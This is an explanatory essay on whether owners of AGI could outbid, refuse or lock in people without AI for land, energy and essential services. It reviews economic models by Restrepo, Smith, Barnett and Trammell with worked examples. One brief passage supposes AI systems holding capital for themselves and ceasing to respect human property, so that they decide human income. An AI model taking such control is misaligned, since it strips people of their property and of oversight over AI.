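# Whether AI owners would shut others out of land, energy and essential services, and what could stop them

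## What the question is and why ownership matters

Most adults live mainly by selling their work. If machines come to do all paid work more cheaply than people can, that income disappears, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would be left for people who own none of the machines. Some argue that these people could still work for each other. A carpenter could make a table for a barber in exchange for haircuts, for example, though the carpenter would need timber, the barber would need electricity, and both would need somewhere to work. The dispute is over whether the owners of the machines could cut off things like these, and whether they would.

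### A town beside a machine-run company

A town of 10,000 people who own no AI might sit next to a company whose software and robots do all of its work, from mining to design to deliveries. The company has *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which here means AI that, with robots where needed, can do any paid work a person can do. Some writers define AGI less strictly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites arguments that today's models already count as AGI because they match people across many cognitive tasks. It reserves the term *transformative AI* for machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans and without help. Both kinds run on *compute*, the computing power that chips and data centers provide. An *AI owner* is the person, company or state that holds the machines, software and compute and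 receives their income.

The townspeople can teach, nurse, cook, mend roofs and grow vegetables for one another, but they cannot make copper, fertilizer or insulin. Their water comes from a river that other people also use, and their electricity, phone service and payment networks come from outside the town. Some of these are *essential inputs*, things people cannot live or produce without. The town could manage for years without new copper but only a few days without water.

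To buy from outside, the town has to sell something outside, and outside buyers will pay no more for its labor than a machine costs to do the same job. Suppose a machine does an hour of any kind of work for one dollar. If 5,000 adults each sold 2,000 hours a year at that price, the town would earn $10 million a year, or $1,000 per resident, and the adults would have no working time left to provide for each other.

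Whether $1,000 is a disaster depends on what the imports cost. Anything that machines can make from plentiful materials gets cheap for the same reason that the town's labor does, so the insulin might cost next to nothing. But land is the standard example of a *fixed factor*, an input whose supply cannot expand much however many robots there are, and its price depends on what the richest user will pay. Most of what a landowner collects is what economists call *rent*, which is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it takes to keep that thing in supply. A field, for example, would still be there if its owner got nothing for it. The town could therefore fall below *subsistence*, the least income on which a person can stay alive, even while manufactured goods cost less than ever.

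Many residents also own houses they could sell, but these are a poor hedge. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel note that the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and that a cheap house is almost uniquely useless to an automated economy. It plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Little of its value is in the land, since the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture. A resident who owns farmland or water rights outright is much better placed, having both the input and something the company may want.

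The town can also sell its consent, at least for now. Data-center companies facing a public backlash in Texas have put $340 million into rural projects there (Lozano Carver, 2026, *To win over locals, data centers pump $340M into rural Texas projects*). Companies have reason to spend like this only while local people can obstruct them by voting, suing or holding up a permit.

Lowell, Massachusetts, gives a faint idea of the change in what an outside company wants from a place. *Heat adds to strains on areas with data centers* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a data center there on the site of an abandoned spaghetti factory that had employed generations of neighbors. The operator's chief executive, Jeff Markley, says he picked Lowell for its abundant cooling water, of which the center uses about 118,000 gallons a day at the height of summer. The water comes from the same river that powered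 the city's cotton mills in the 19th century. Those mills also needed the townspeople's labor, which is not part of Markley's stated reason for choosing Lowell.

### Three ways to lose access

The town could lose its water or power if others outbid it, if suppliers refuse to serve it, or if it comes to depend on a service whose owner can change the terms. The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

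Outbidding requires no ill will, only that AI owners pay more for an input than other people can afford. *Virginia county tells schools, businesses to 'conserve electricity'* (Hale, 2026) reports a mild case from July 2026 in Henrico County, Virginia, where electricity bills rose 25% in a month while demand from data centers strained the grid. Nobody set out to deprive the county's schools of power. People with wages can usually absorb a rise like that, but people living on $1,000 a year could not. The natural remedy is money, either as cash or as a share in the assets that are rising in value. Building more supply also works where that is possible. Where it isn't, payments from a cash-only remedy have to keep pace with whatever the owners are willing to bid, so it may be safer to reserve a physical quantity of water or land for residents.

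A refusal is different, because the owner won't sell at any price the town could offer, or deliberately restricts the supply. The owner might want to hold back a rival or get the town's land cheaply, or might simply decide that a few thousand poor customers aren't worth the paperwork. Cash doesn't help in this case. The town needs either another seller or a law that requires this one to supply it, like the duty many utilities have to serve all customers. Such a law works only to the extent that a government is willing to enforce it.

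Suppose an AI company offers a town free medical diagnosis that is better than any doctor's. The town closes its clinic, the doctors retire and nobody trains new ones. Ten years later the company starts charging, attaches conditions or drops the service. It never outbids anyone, and it refuses nobody until the town has no alternative. A duty to serve everyone would not protect the town if the company could still set its own terms. Protection has to be in place before the town becomes dependent, through a long contract, a second supplier, a copy of the software that the town controls, or a regulator with power over the terms as well as the supply.

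Real cases tend to mix these. The California side of Lake Tahoe is losing its main source of electricity, and the reason is in dispute. The local utility, Liberty, has between 46,000 and 50,000 customers, depending on the source. According to Carollo's *Lake Tahoe isn't sure where it's power will come from* (2026), Liberty gets about a quarter of its power from solar plants in Nevada and buys the rest from NV Energy, a larger Nevada utility that has said it will stop selling because of its own needs. Liberty cannot easily buy from California instead, because its lines run only to the Nevada grid and a link westward would require a big new transmission line over the Sierra, according to CapRadio's *What's really going on with Tahoe's power situation* (2026).

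Liberty told California's regulator that "unprecedented large load growth" from data centers led NV Energy to say in 2025 that it could not go on meeting all of Liberty's needs. The growth is real, and the dozen data-center projects in NV Energy's own plan would draw 5,900 megawatts, almost three times the capacity of the Hoover Dam. But NV Energy says data centers had no influence on its decision. The deal dates from 2009 and was always temporary, as Plautz (2026) also notes in *This Lake Tahoe community needs new electricity*. Liberty concedes that the deal would have ended sooner or later, so data centers can at most have changed the timing. Tahoe depended on NV Energy regardless of data centers, and it will go on relying on NV Energy's wires whoever sells it the power.

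Both utilities say that no Tahoe customer will lose service, and by December 2026 the bidding to replace NV Energy had closed with "strong interest" from suppliers (Peterson 2026, *Competitive bidding window for new Liberty energy supplier has closed*). The new supply should start in 2028 if the regulator approves. Residents fear higher bills, and they already pay 41 to 46 cents per kilowatt-hour, up from 12 to 15 cents in early 2018. When there are several competing sellers, a regulator and customers who earn wages, losing a main supplier probably just means a higher price. The imaginary town has almost no wages, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would still have competing sellers and a regulator.

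### Who the owners might be

Ownership matters more as people earn less from work. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, so earnings from work are spread fairly widely, while capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. They expect the ownership of AI to be even more unequal. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a finished one can be copied almost instantly to all available hardware, which favors a few winners.

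In their model, once machines can do every essential task, the share of income that goes to human work falls toward zero and the share that goes to physical capital rises toward 100%. The share earned by AI software may boom temporarily, but it eventually dwindles too, because software can multiply faster than the chips and robots it runs on, and the scarcer input earns the income. If that is right, the owners who matter most in the long run are those who hold the hardware, who may not be the same people who write the models.

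Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had roughly a quarter, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other leading developer at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, but it owned very little of the hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic was in the same position. Both therefore depend on terms that other companies set.

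The five companies have millions of shareholders, who hold very unequal amounts. The usual measure of inequality is the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every household has the same amount and 1 if a single household has everything. It is calculated from a curve showing the share of the total held by the poorest 10% of households, the poorest 20%, and so on up to everyone. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal, and inequality makes the curve sag below it. The coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under the curve.

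For US income before taxes and benefits the Gini is 0.42, and for wealth 0.75. For publicly traded stock, Growiec and colleagues cite a figure above 0.9. It comes from Trammell and Patel, who found no direct estimate and calculated one from the holdings of four groups in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

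The area under that curve is slightly less than 0.05, which gives a Gini of 0.90. This calculation treats everyone within a group as holding the same amount. Holdings within the top 1% are surely very uneven, so Trammell and Patel think the true figure is probably well over 0.9.

Official data roughly match the table. The bottom half of households held 1.1% of stock and mutual fund shares in early 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). The top 1% held 49.8% in mid-2024 (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2024), about four points below the table's 54%. Moving those four points to the next 9% of households would lower the calculated Gini by less than 0.01.

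These figures cover every kind of listed company, so they are only a stand-in for the ownership of AI. AI ownership is probably more concentrated, because AI startups often stay private during their fastest growth, when small investors cannot buy in. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock. Various proposals to spread ownership more widely are based on figures like these.

The town's risks depend on who the owner is. When five companies hold most of the compute, a handful of executives can decide to refuse a customer or rewrite a contract. If ownership were spread among millions of uncoordinated shareholders, the more likely danger would be that the town is outbid. (Even if shares are widely held, the same few executives may still control the company.) If a state owned the machines, it would both supply the town and hear complaints about the supply.

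Where the owners live also matters. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a modeling study, compares a country whose own residents hold the AI with one where foreigners do. Inequality within the country is higher with domestic owners, because the income collects in their hands instead of going abroad. But the government can tax owners and income that stay in the country. In the simulation, a 5% wealth tax brings inequality back down to about the level under foreign ownership.

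All four main views of the question assume that people, companies or governments continue to control what the AI does. If AI systems came to hold capital for themselves, Growiec and colleagues expect the human share of the economy to shrink gradually toward nothing, even if the systems respected human property. If the systems stopped respecting it, the AI would decide how much income humans received, and what human owners wanted would no longer matter much.

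Some people think those without AI could carry on much as they do now, in what the economist Pascual Restrepo calls a no-AGI zone. Others expect AI owners to outbid everyone else for land and energy without meaning any harm. Some fear that owners would withhold inputs on purpose, while others hope that generosity or moral duty would keep access open. They disagree about how scarce land and energy would become, whether any service would lack a substitute, what the law can compel owners to supply, and whether governments would keep using their powers for people whose work nobody needs.

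## The view that people could carry on without AI

On this view, workers as a group cannot lose from AGI because they can always go back to what they did before it came. If the people of a town fed, housed and nursed one another last year, they still have the skills to do so after the machines arrive. At worst, they can ignore the machines. Restrepo (2025) gives a formal proof of this argument in *We Won't be Missed*, written for a conference volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research. (He has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, the AI company, since May 2025.) The proof is correct given its assumptions, but most of the disagreement is about one of them, that only compute and human skill are scarce.

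### How wages settle

In Restrepo's model, the economy consists of many kinds of work, and people or computers can do each of them. Matching one person at a given kind of work takes a certain amount of compute. AGI means that this amount is finite for all work, including plumbing and psychotherapy. It may still be too large to be worth using, because compute is limited at any moment and has other uses. Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

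He calls a kind of work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives food, energy, infrastructure and defense as likely examples. Other work is *supplementary*, such as crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because if people alone did one of these jobs, it would hold the economy back while compute accumulated elsewhere. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

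From then on, a worker is worth as much as the compute he or she saves. Suppose that replicating a plumber takes 20 units of compute, and that a unit put to its best use produces $2,000 of output a year. Nobody will pay the plumber more than $40,000 a year, since compute can do the same job for that. But competition between employers will keep the wage from falling much below $40,000, because hiring the plumber frees 20 units for other uses. People whose work isn't automated earn less than the compute needed to replicate them would cost. If they earned more, employers would save money by automating their work.

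When all work is a bottleneck, total output settles at *A* × (*Q* + *H*). Here *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replicate the whole workforce, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. Wages add up to *A* × *H*, so labor's share of income is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 100 and *Q* grows from 100 to 9,900, labor's share drops from 50% to 1% although nobody's wage has changed.

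Restrepo thinks *Q* could grow much further than that. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He cites a long-run estimate of 10^54, which would make labor's share practically zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* lists at least five earlier models with the same result, though it warns that people may want some goods precisely because a human made them. In Restrepo's conference slides, such work supports rising wages only for a few stars.

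### The proof, with ten workers

Total wages can grow even as their share of income shrinks, if income grows fast enough. Under Restrepo's Proposition 6, total wages are never lower after AGI arrives than they were before.

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 workers each produced $50,000 before AGI, and the average wage drops to $40,000 after it arrives. Ten workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce then move to a no-AGI zone, where they work exactly as people did before. The model has *constant returns to scale*, meaning that 1% of the inputs makes 1% of the output, so the ten produce $500,000.

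Under competition, a wage equals what the worker adds to output, so losing ten workers paid $40,000 each lowers the AGI economy's output by about $400,000, and their move raises total output by $100,000. But a competitive economy already arranges its people and machines to produce as much as possible, so no such gain is available. The average wage therefore cannot have dropped below $50,000.

Nobody has to go anywhere. If wages fell to $40,000, someone could hire ten workers at $41,000 each, run a business without AI and keep $90,000. Others would do the same, and their bidding for workers would push wages back up to $50,000.

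The floor applies to total wages, not to each person's wage. If ten people each earned $50,000 before AI, nine could end up earning $20,000 and one $400,000, and total wages would have risen. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models this with two types of labor. Once AI is in use, one type earns less than before and the other gains enough to raise the total. The nine who lost income could not get their old wages back by leaving the AI economy, because the old way of producing needs the old mix of skills and the tenth worker has no reason to give up $400,000 to join them.

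### What the proof takes for granted

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) reached a similar result for new technology in general, eight years before Restrepo. In its model, new technology raises the average real wage as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. The paper also lists the other conditions this result requires, and they are a good guide to where the no-AGI zone could fail.

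Competition matters because somebody has to be willing and able to start a business that runs without AI. Caselli and Manning find that if sellers add a constant markup to their costs, better technology still raises the real wage of at least one type of worker. If the technology makes markups rise, wages can fall for everyone. Similarly, in the monopoly case in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, total wages keep growing as AI improves only if AI's productivity grows faster than the monopolist's markup.

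The usual argument for constant returns is that anyone can build a second copy of a factory next to the first. A zone would instead have to shrink the whole economy to a hundredth of its size and still keep at least 1% of the output. Barbershops can be scaled down this way, but power grids and cancer wards can't. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for whole economies, because natural resources take only a small share of income and because opening the border between two similar countries doesn't raise output in either very much, which suggests that size matters little. He adds that this holds near present conditions, which a world full of AGI would not be. On this evidence, a zone of 100 million people could probably reproduce most of its old standard of living, but a town of 10,000 could not.

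People also have to be free to leave the AI economy, and needing dollars can prevent that even if nobody physically stops them. A household with a mortgage owes dollars every month, which it can't get by bartering inside the AI-free zone. It also needs dollars for taxes and for license fees on anything under patent.

The most important assumption is that compute and skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo writes that if the economy relies on other finite resources, "the logic breaks down", because the zone has to compete for them with the AGI economy. He still expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. How far it could do so depends on physical limits. Restrepo's July 2025 draft already contained the caveat about finite resources, and the October version adds a fallback in a footnote.

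### Who holds the land

According to the footnote, wages plus the returns to land and other scarce factors would still rise even if AGI did not expand the supply of land. The proof is the same as before, except that the ten workers take 1% of the land with them. They produce 1% of the old output, and the AGI economy loses their wages plus the rent on that land. So wages and rents together cannot be lower than the old total. Restrepo concludes that AGI cannot make "us" collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

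That is true of humanity as a whole, but most people don't own much land. Suppose 100 workers grow wheat on 100 acres, and the harvest in sacks is 10 times the square root of the product of workers and acres. This is a textbook formula with constant returns, in which half the income goes to labor and half to land. The harvest is 1,000 sacks, and each worker's labor and each acre earn 5 sacks. Then an AI owner brings in machines that do the work of 9,900 people. The harvest rises to 10,000 sacks, but there is now 100 times as much labor on the same land, so a worker's labor earns only half a sack, while an acre earns 50.

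| Income in sacks per year | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who owns one acre | 10 | 50.5 |
| Worker who owns no land | 5 | 0.5 |
| Landlord who owns all 100 acres | 500 | 5,000 |
| All wages and rents together | 1,000 | 5,050 |

If each worker owns an acre, the no-AGI zone works as Restrepo describes. An owner who wants nothing to do with machines can still grow 10 sacks by farming her acre by hand, and one who rents it out gets five times as much. If one landlord owns all the land, landless workers can't form such a zone, because renting an acre costs 50 sacks and a person working it by hand grows only 10. At that rent, a landless worker does best by renting a hundredth of an acre, growing one sack and handing over half of it. That leaves her half a sack, the same as the wage from the employer who runs the machines. If it takes 3 sacks a year to stay alive, the landless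 starve even though the economy produces ten times as much food as before. The footnote is correct in both cases, since wages and rents total 5,050 sacks whoever owns the land.

How far the wage falls depends on land's share of income. If land took a tenth of income instead of half, the same machines would lower the wage only from 9 sacks to 5.7, and it would not fall below 3 until machine workers outnumbered people by about 59,000 to one. Restrepo's model assumes that compute grows without limit, so machine workers would eventually reach that ratio. Caselli and Manning anticipated the general problem, writing that if robots needed some rare earth, the benefits might go to whoever owned it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its pessimistic case on scarce inputs of this kind.

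Owning land may not be enough to stay out of the AGI economy. Suppose land sells for 20 times its yearly rent and the county taxes it at 1% of its market value. The acre that rents for 50 sacks a year is then worth 1,000 sacks, and the yearly tax is 10 sacks, which is everything its owner can grow by hand. She would have to rent out or sell part of the acre to pay. A zone that wants to stay out therefore also needs a tax bill that doesn't depend on what AI owners would bid for the land.

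Landowners may also prefer to rent out some of their land. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026), the share of a fixed good that a person uses is a weighted average of his share of purchasing power and his share of the asset. With equal weights, a household that owned 1% of the land and had almost no other income would use about half a percent and rent out the rest. It would have less land for its own use, but it would not be shut out.

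Tools raise the same problem as land. In Restrepo's pre-AGI economy, workers need only their skills, but real workers also use ovens, tractors and X-ray machines. In one of Trammell's examples, capital can either equip workers or go into production that uses only robots. As robots improve, capital shifts to them and wages fall toward zero, even though returns to scale are constant and land plays no part. A commenter on a forum post, *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”*, pointed out that these workers would be much better off in an economy closed off from the robots, because the capital would then have to stay with them. That works if the workers own their tools. If outsiders own them, the zone would have to stop the owners from removing their property, which is close to expropriation. Tools are at least easier to replace than land, so a zone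 that started out poor could save and build more of them if it could get the materials.

### Objections from Restrepo's discussants

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, accept that AGI could free growth from its dependence on human labor, but they consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo's results require AI to be able to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. The supply of rare earth minerals, for example, might limit growth however capable the machines were.

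They also question the comparison in Proposition 6, which sets the AGI economy against one with no compute, although people today already work with computers. Suppose the average worker would earn $30,000 without computers and earns $50,000 with them. The proposition then guarantees only $30,000, so a fall from $50,000 to $35,000 would not contradict it. Restrepo's own analysis of the transition allows for such falls. If a shortage of compute is what limits automation, total wages rise throughout the transition. If the limit is that nobody has yet worked out how to automate certain jobs, people in those jobs can earn a large premium and suddenly lose it. A no-AGI zone could try to preserve the economy of 2025, including its computers. But the workers would have to take their share of the computers with them, so ownership would matter as it did for land.

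Thompson and colleagues' last objection to the benefit for workers is political. Restrepo assumes that people are paid what they add to output, but Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AGI firms could gain overwhelming political power, and that pay would then depend on other things.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends the model and reaches a more encouraging result for workers, at least for a while. It starts from the observation that perceiving and handling things, which people find easy, takes far more computation than mathematics does. In its numerical example, a mental job and a physical job are equally important, but the physical one takes ten million times as much compute to automate. With compute growing about 22% a year, machines take over the mental job after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. In between, labor keeps about half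 of all income.

The 92-year figure depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, the wait would be about 27 years. Thompson and colleagues give a reason to expect slower growth. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

Bara also shows that labor would keep a share forever if compute stopped growing early enough, or if some essential physical job were impossible to automate. The second case would mean that AGI had never arrived. The long delay may be the more useful result for a no-AGI zone, because as long as outsiders need human labor, the zone has something to sell and doesn't have to be self-sufficient.

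### What a real zone would lack

Restrepo's ten workers import nothing because they are a scale model of the entire old economy. A real zone would be more like the town of 10,000, which has to sell something to outsiders to pay for its imports. One speaker in the discussion *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) notes that even people who mainly served one another would want automated goods.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz write that if technology lowers the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, the entire country may be worse off, with no winners at home for its government to tax to help the losers. A zone that exported furniture and vegetables would face this risk, because it would compete with machine-made goods in both markets. Machine-made imports such as insulin might be cheap enough for the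 zone to buy with income from a few visitors a year. The serious problem would be imports that stayed expensive, such as fuel or copper, or that had only one seller.

The zone could also run short of spare parts and know-how, though these gaps are less obvious. Acemoglu (2024) notes that under competition and constant returns, more capital always raises wages, provided that it doesn't change the techniques firms use. The zone depends on the old techniques remaining available. A dentist can go on working as she did in 2025 only while somebody makes drill bits that fit her drill and somebody trains her successor. Once the outside world has switched to machines that need neither, working the old way costs more, and some of the old techniques are lost. People who set up a zone on the day AGI arrived would have a much better chance than those who tried 20 years later, after their clinics had closed.

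Restrepo lists national security and policing among the bottleneck jobs that machines take over. A community that refused AGI could not match an army or police force that used it, so it would have to rely on someone else's machines to protect its land.

The forum post *wages under superintelligence* predicts that people will be priced out of the market for capital and have to live on what they can earn with their bare hands. One commenter replies that the Amish, the Inuit and the Sentinelese, an isolated people in the Andaman Islands, already live better than that, and sees no reason why such enclaves should disappear. These groups are evidence that people can opt out of a much richer economy. But Amish farmers own land, sell to outsiders and can go to court if someone takes their fields. The Sentinelese have their island to themselves partly because the Indian government forbids anyone to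 land there.

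## The view that owners would outbid everyone else

The landlord in the wheat example rented his land to whoever paid most, without any ill will toward the landless workers. The owner of the machines could pay 50 sacks for an acre on which a person working by hand grew 10. Some economists and AI researchers think AI owners could similarly outbid everyone else for land, water and power across a whole economy. One of them, Noah Smith, is better known for an optimistic argument about jobs.

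### Why a worse doctor can still find work

Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, published *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2024 and reposted it in 2026 with a new preface. The essay rests on *comparative advantage*, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

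In Smith's main example, one gigaflop of compute lets an AI doctor hold a one-hour appointment worth $1,000 to the patient, compared with $200 for a human doctor's. But the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it on the patient would forgo $1,000 of value. The compute therefore goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

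Technologists often reply that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society will find more valuable uses for its compute, so spending an hour of it on one task will always mean giving up another. He adds that if income per person reached $10 million a year, people might not hesitate to pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

The human doctor keeps her comparative advantage, but her fee depends on the price of compute. Suppose one AI appointment uses a gigaflop and does as much good as five of hers. Nobody will then pay her more than a fifth of the price of a gigaflop, or more than the $200 her appointment is worth. If a gigaflop rents for $2,000, she can charge the full $200. If compute becomes plentiful and a gigaflop rents for $100, she can charge at most $20.

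*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, but not what anyone earns. Around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone else.

### The limit has to bind AI and not people

Smith's argument depends on a constraint that limits AI without also limiting people. Compute is such a constraint, since people don't need chips to think, but a shortage of energy would limit people too, because they need it for food, heating and nearly everything they buy.

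Suppose that for each hour the doctor works, her food, housing and heating take as much energy as running two gigaflops for an hour. While chips are scarce, this does her no harm, because every chip already has the energy it needs. Nobody gains by buying more, so energy stays cheap. But if anyone can turn energy into compute at almost no other cost, AI owners will pay as much for energy as the compute can earn. Her upkeep for each hour of work will then cost as much as renting two gigaflops for an hour, while her work is worth at most a fifth of the rent on one. Her living costs will therefore be at least ten times her pay, whether a gigaflop rents for $2,000 or $2.

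Smith doubts that turning energy into compute will ever be that easy. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices haven't changed much over time. The blogger Steve Newman challenged him on this by email in March 2024 and published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (Newman, 2024). Newman pointed out that even if the newest kind of factory became too expensive, companies could keep building the previous kind, and Smith agreed. Newman also asked why someone who cared only about growth would feed and house inefficient workers when the same land, materials and electricity could go into chip factories and solar panels. Smith said that whether this would happen depended on the technology.

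By the end they agreed on most of it. If neither nature nor the law limits the resources going into AI, and nobody redistributes the income, a potentially large part of the population could end up destitute. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind, which is how AGI is defined here.

The 2026 preface puts this concern first. Smith writes there that the real danger from AI is that "it'll gobble up all the land and energy," not that it will take all the jobs, and that the essay can be read as a case for some limit on data centers. In August 2026, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he called competition for natural resources the real point of the original essay. He named two safeguards, sharing out the income from AI or reserving enough resources for people. He opposes banning data centers now because he thinks their construction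 is keeping the US economy afloat. He notes that they already use more than 7% of US electricity, but he doesn't think AI competes with people for water yet.

Smith and Restrepo therefore worry about the same kind of input, although Restrepo assumes compute grows without limit and Smith expects it to stay scarce. Neither argument implies that people who own no land or energy would be protected once those become the bottleneck.

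### How wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett wrote the Epoch AI essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that far within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. His argument starts from the *Cobb-Douglas production function*, a standard formula for how much an economy produces:

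*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1 or less. The wage is again what one more worker adds to output, which here is the derivative of *Y* with respect to *L*:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ

Because *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so the wage falls when labor grows and everything else stays the same. If AGI can do any job, each AI worker adds to *L*. Better technology and more capital push the wage back up.

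Barnett thinks capital might be the first thing to run short. AI workers can multiply as fast as factories turn out chips, and the world's compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. That shortage could pass, since AI workers can also build railroads. Land can't grow in the same way, so Barnett adds it to the formula:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

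*W* is land, and the three exponents now add up to 1. Suppose that labor earns 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%, so that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and that the wage starts at $50,000. With technology unchanged, a flood of AI workers has these effects:

| What grows along with labor | Wage with 1,000 times the labor | Wage with 1,000,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,200 | $200 |
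| Capital | $25,000 | $12,600 |
| Capital and land | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If only land is fixed, the damage to wages is fairly mild, and a fourfold improvement in technology would make up for a millionfold increase in labor. Barnett expects such progress to keep wages up for many years, possibly even after AGI is in wide use. But he argues that it can't go on forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI workers to the same land lowers wages.

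These wages also don't reflect changes in the price of land. In Barnett's formula, dividing the wage by the rent on an acre gives (*a* / *c*) × (*W* / *L*). Technology and capital do not appear in this ratio because they raise wages and rents in the same proportion. If the amount of labor grows a millionfold, an hour's wage therefore rents a millionth as much land, however much technology improves. People who mainly want manufactured goods could still do well, but those who need land to live on or grow food on could not, unless technology greatly reduced how much of it they needed.

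The formula probably overstates this, because it assumes that land keeps the same share of income forever. If owners could stack machines in towers or put them in deserts or at sea, rents would rise less. How far they rise depends on whether machines need the same land as people.

Before industrialization, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, since hungry people died or had fewer children and the labor supply shrank. AI workers remove that floor because they can keep working as long as their earnings cover their running costs, which may be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

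### Replies to Barnett

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, objected that low wages don't have to mean poverty, because people could live on investments, welfare or charity. Barnett had already made this point, but Crawford complained that it came only in the last two paragraphs of a frightening essay. The essay now also makes it near the top. Even if both men are right, someone with no investments would have to depend on welfare or charity.

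Crawford also asked who would buy the products if nobody had wages. Owners can buy from one another, so they don't need to sell to people without income. One owner might sell robots to another's mining company, which sells copper to a third's data centers, and all of them may want houses, spacecraft or more land.

Nine months after his essay, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predicted in *Life after work* (2025) that wages would collapse but most people would become much richer. They published the piece through Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to create a fully automated world as soon as possible. They compare the change to the end of child labor, when machines made families rich enough to stop sending children to work. They argue that most families own some assets and that even a small amount of capital should be enough to retire on.

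They concede that people with almost no capital might "perhaps even starve", though they think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has grown for a century. For people with some capital, much depends on which assets they own. The poorer half of US households holds about 1% of publicly traded stock. If a small portfolio grows tenfold while land rents grow a hundredfold, its owner can buy more robots but less land.

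Crawford also objects to Barnett counting AI as labor, since machines have always counted as capital and more capital has usually raised wages. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, counts AI as capital and finds that wages could still rise or fall. Full automation raises output but lowers the share that goes to wages, and either effect can be larger. The result depends mostly on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or still work somewhat better alongside them, and on whether doubling all the labor and capital doubles output or, because land doesn't double too, increases it by less.

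Simple versions of his formulas show how much depends on these conditions. The table sets labor at 1 and shows the wage as capital, including robots, grows from 100 to 10,000:

| Output | What the formula assumes | Wage at *K* = 100 | Wage at *K* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√*K* + √*L*)² | Machines still complement people, and doubling both doubles output | 11 | 101 |
| *K* + *L* | Machines are perfect substitutes, and doubling both doubles output | 1 | 1 |
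| √(*K* + *L*) | Machines are perfect substitutes, but doubling both falls short of doubling output | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Many people ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell thinks they are tacitly assuming the bottom row, where robots crowd the land and other resources, and each additional worker, human or robot, adds less. In the middle row, a kilowatt-hour can produce a lot of valuable goods, so the power company charges a lot for it. The robot is then no longer so cheap, and the worker loses nothing.

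Barnett commented that these conditions were almost the same as his own. He finds them plausible in the long run, while Trammell takes no position on how likely they are. Natural resources earn a small share of income today. That share would probably have to rise a good deal before outbidding threatened wages generally, but owners could outbid others for a single river or power grid much sooner.

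### Two bids for one hectare

US prices from 2026 show how far apart two bids for the same land can be. The average cash rent for cropland was $160 an acre (about $395 a hectare), according to Farm Policy News' *US cropland tops 6000 per acre for first time in 2026* (2026).

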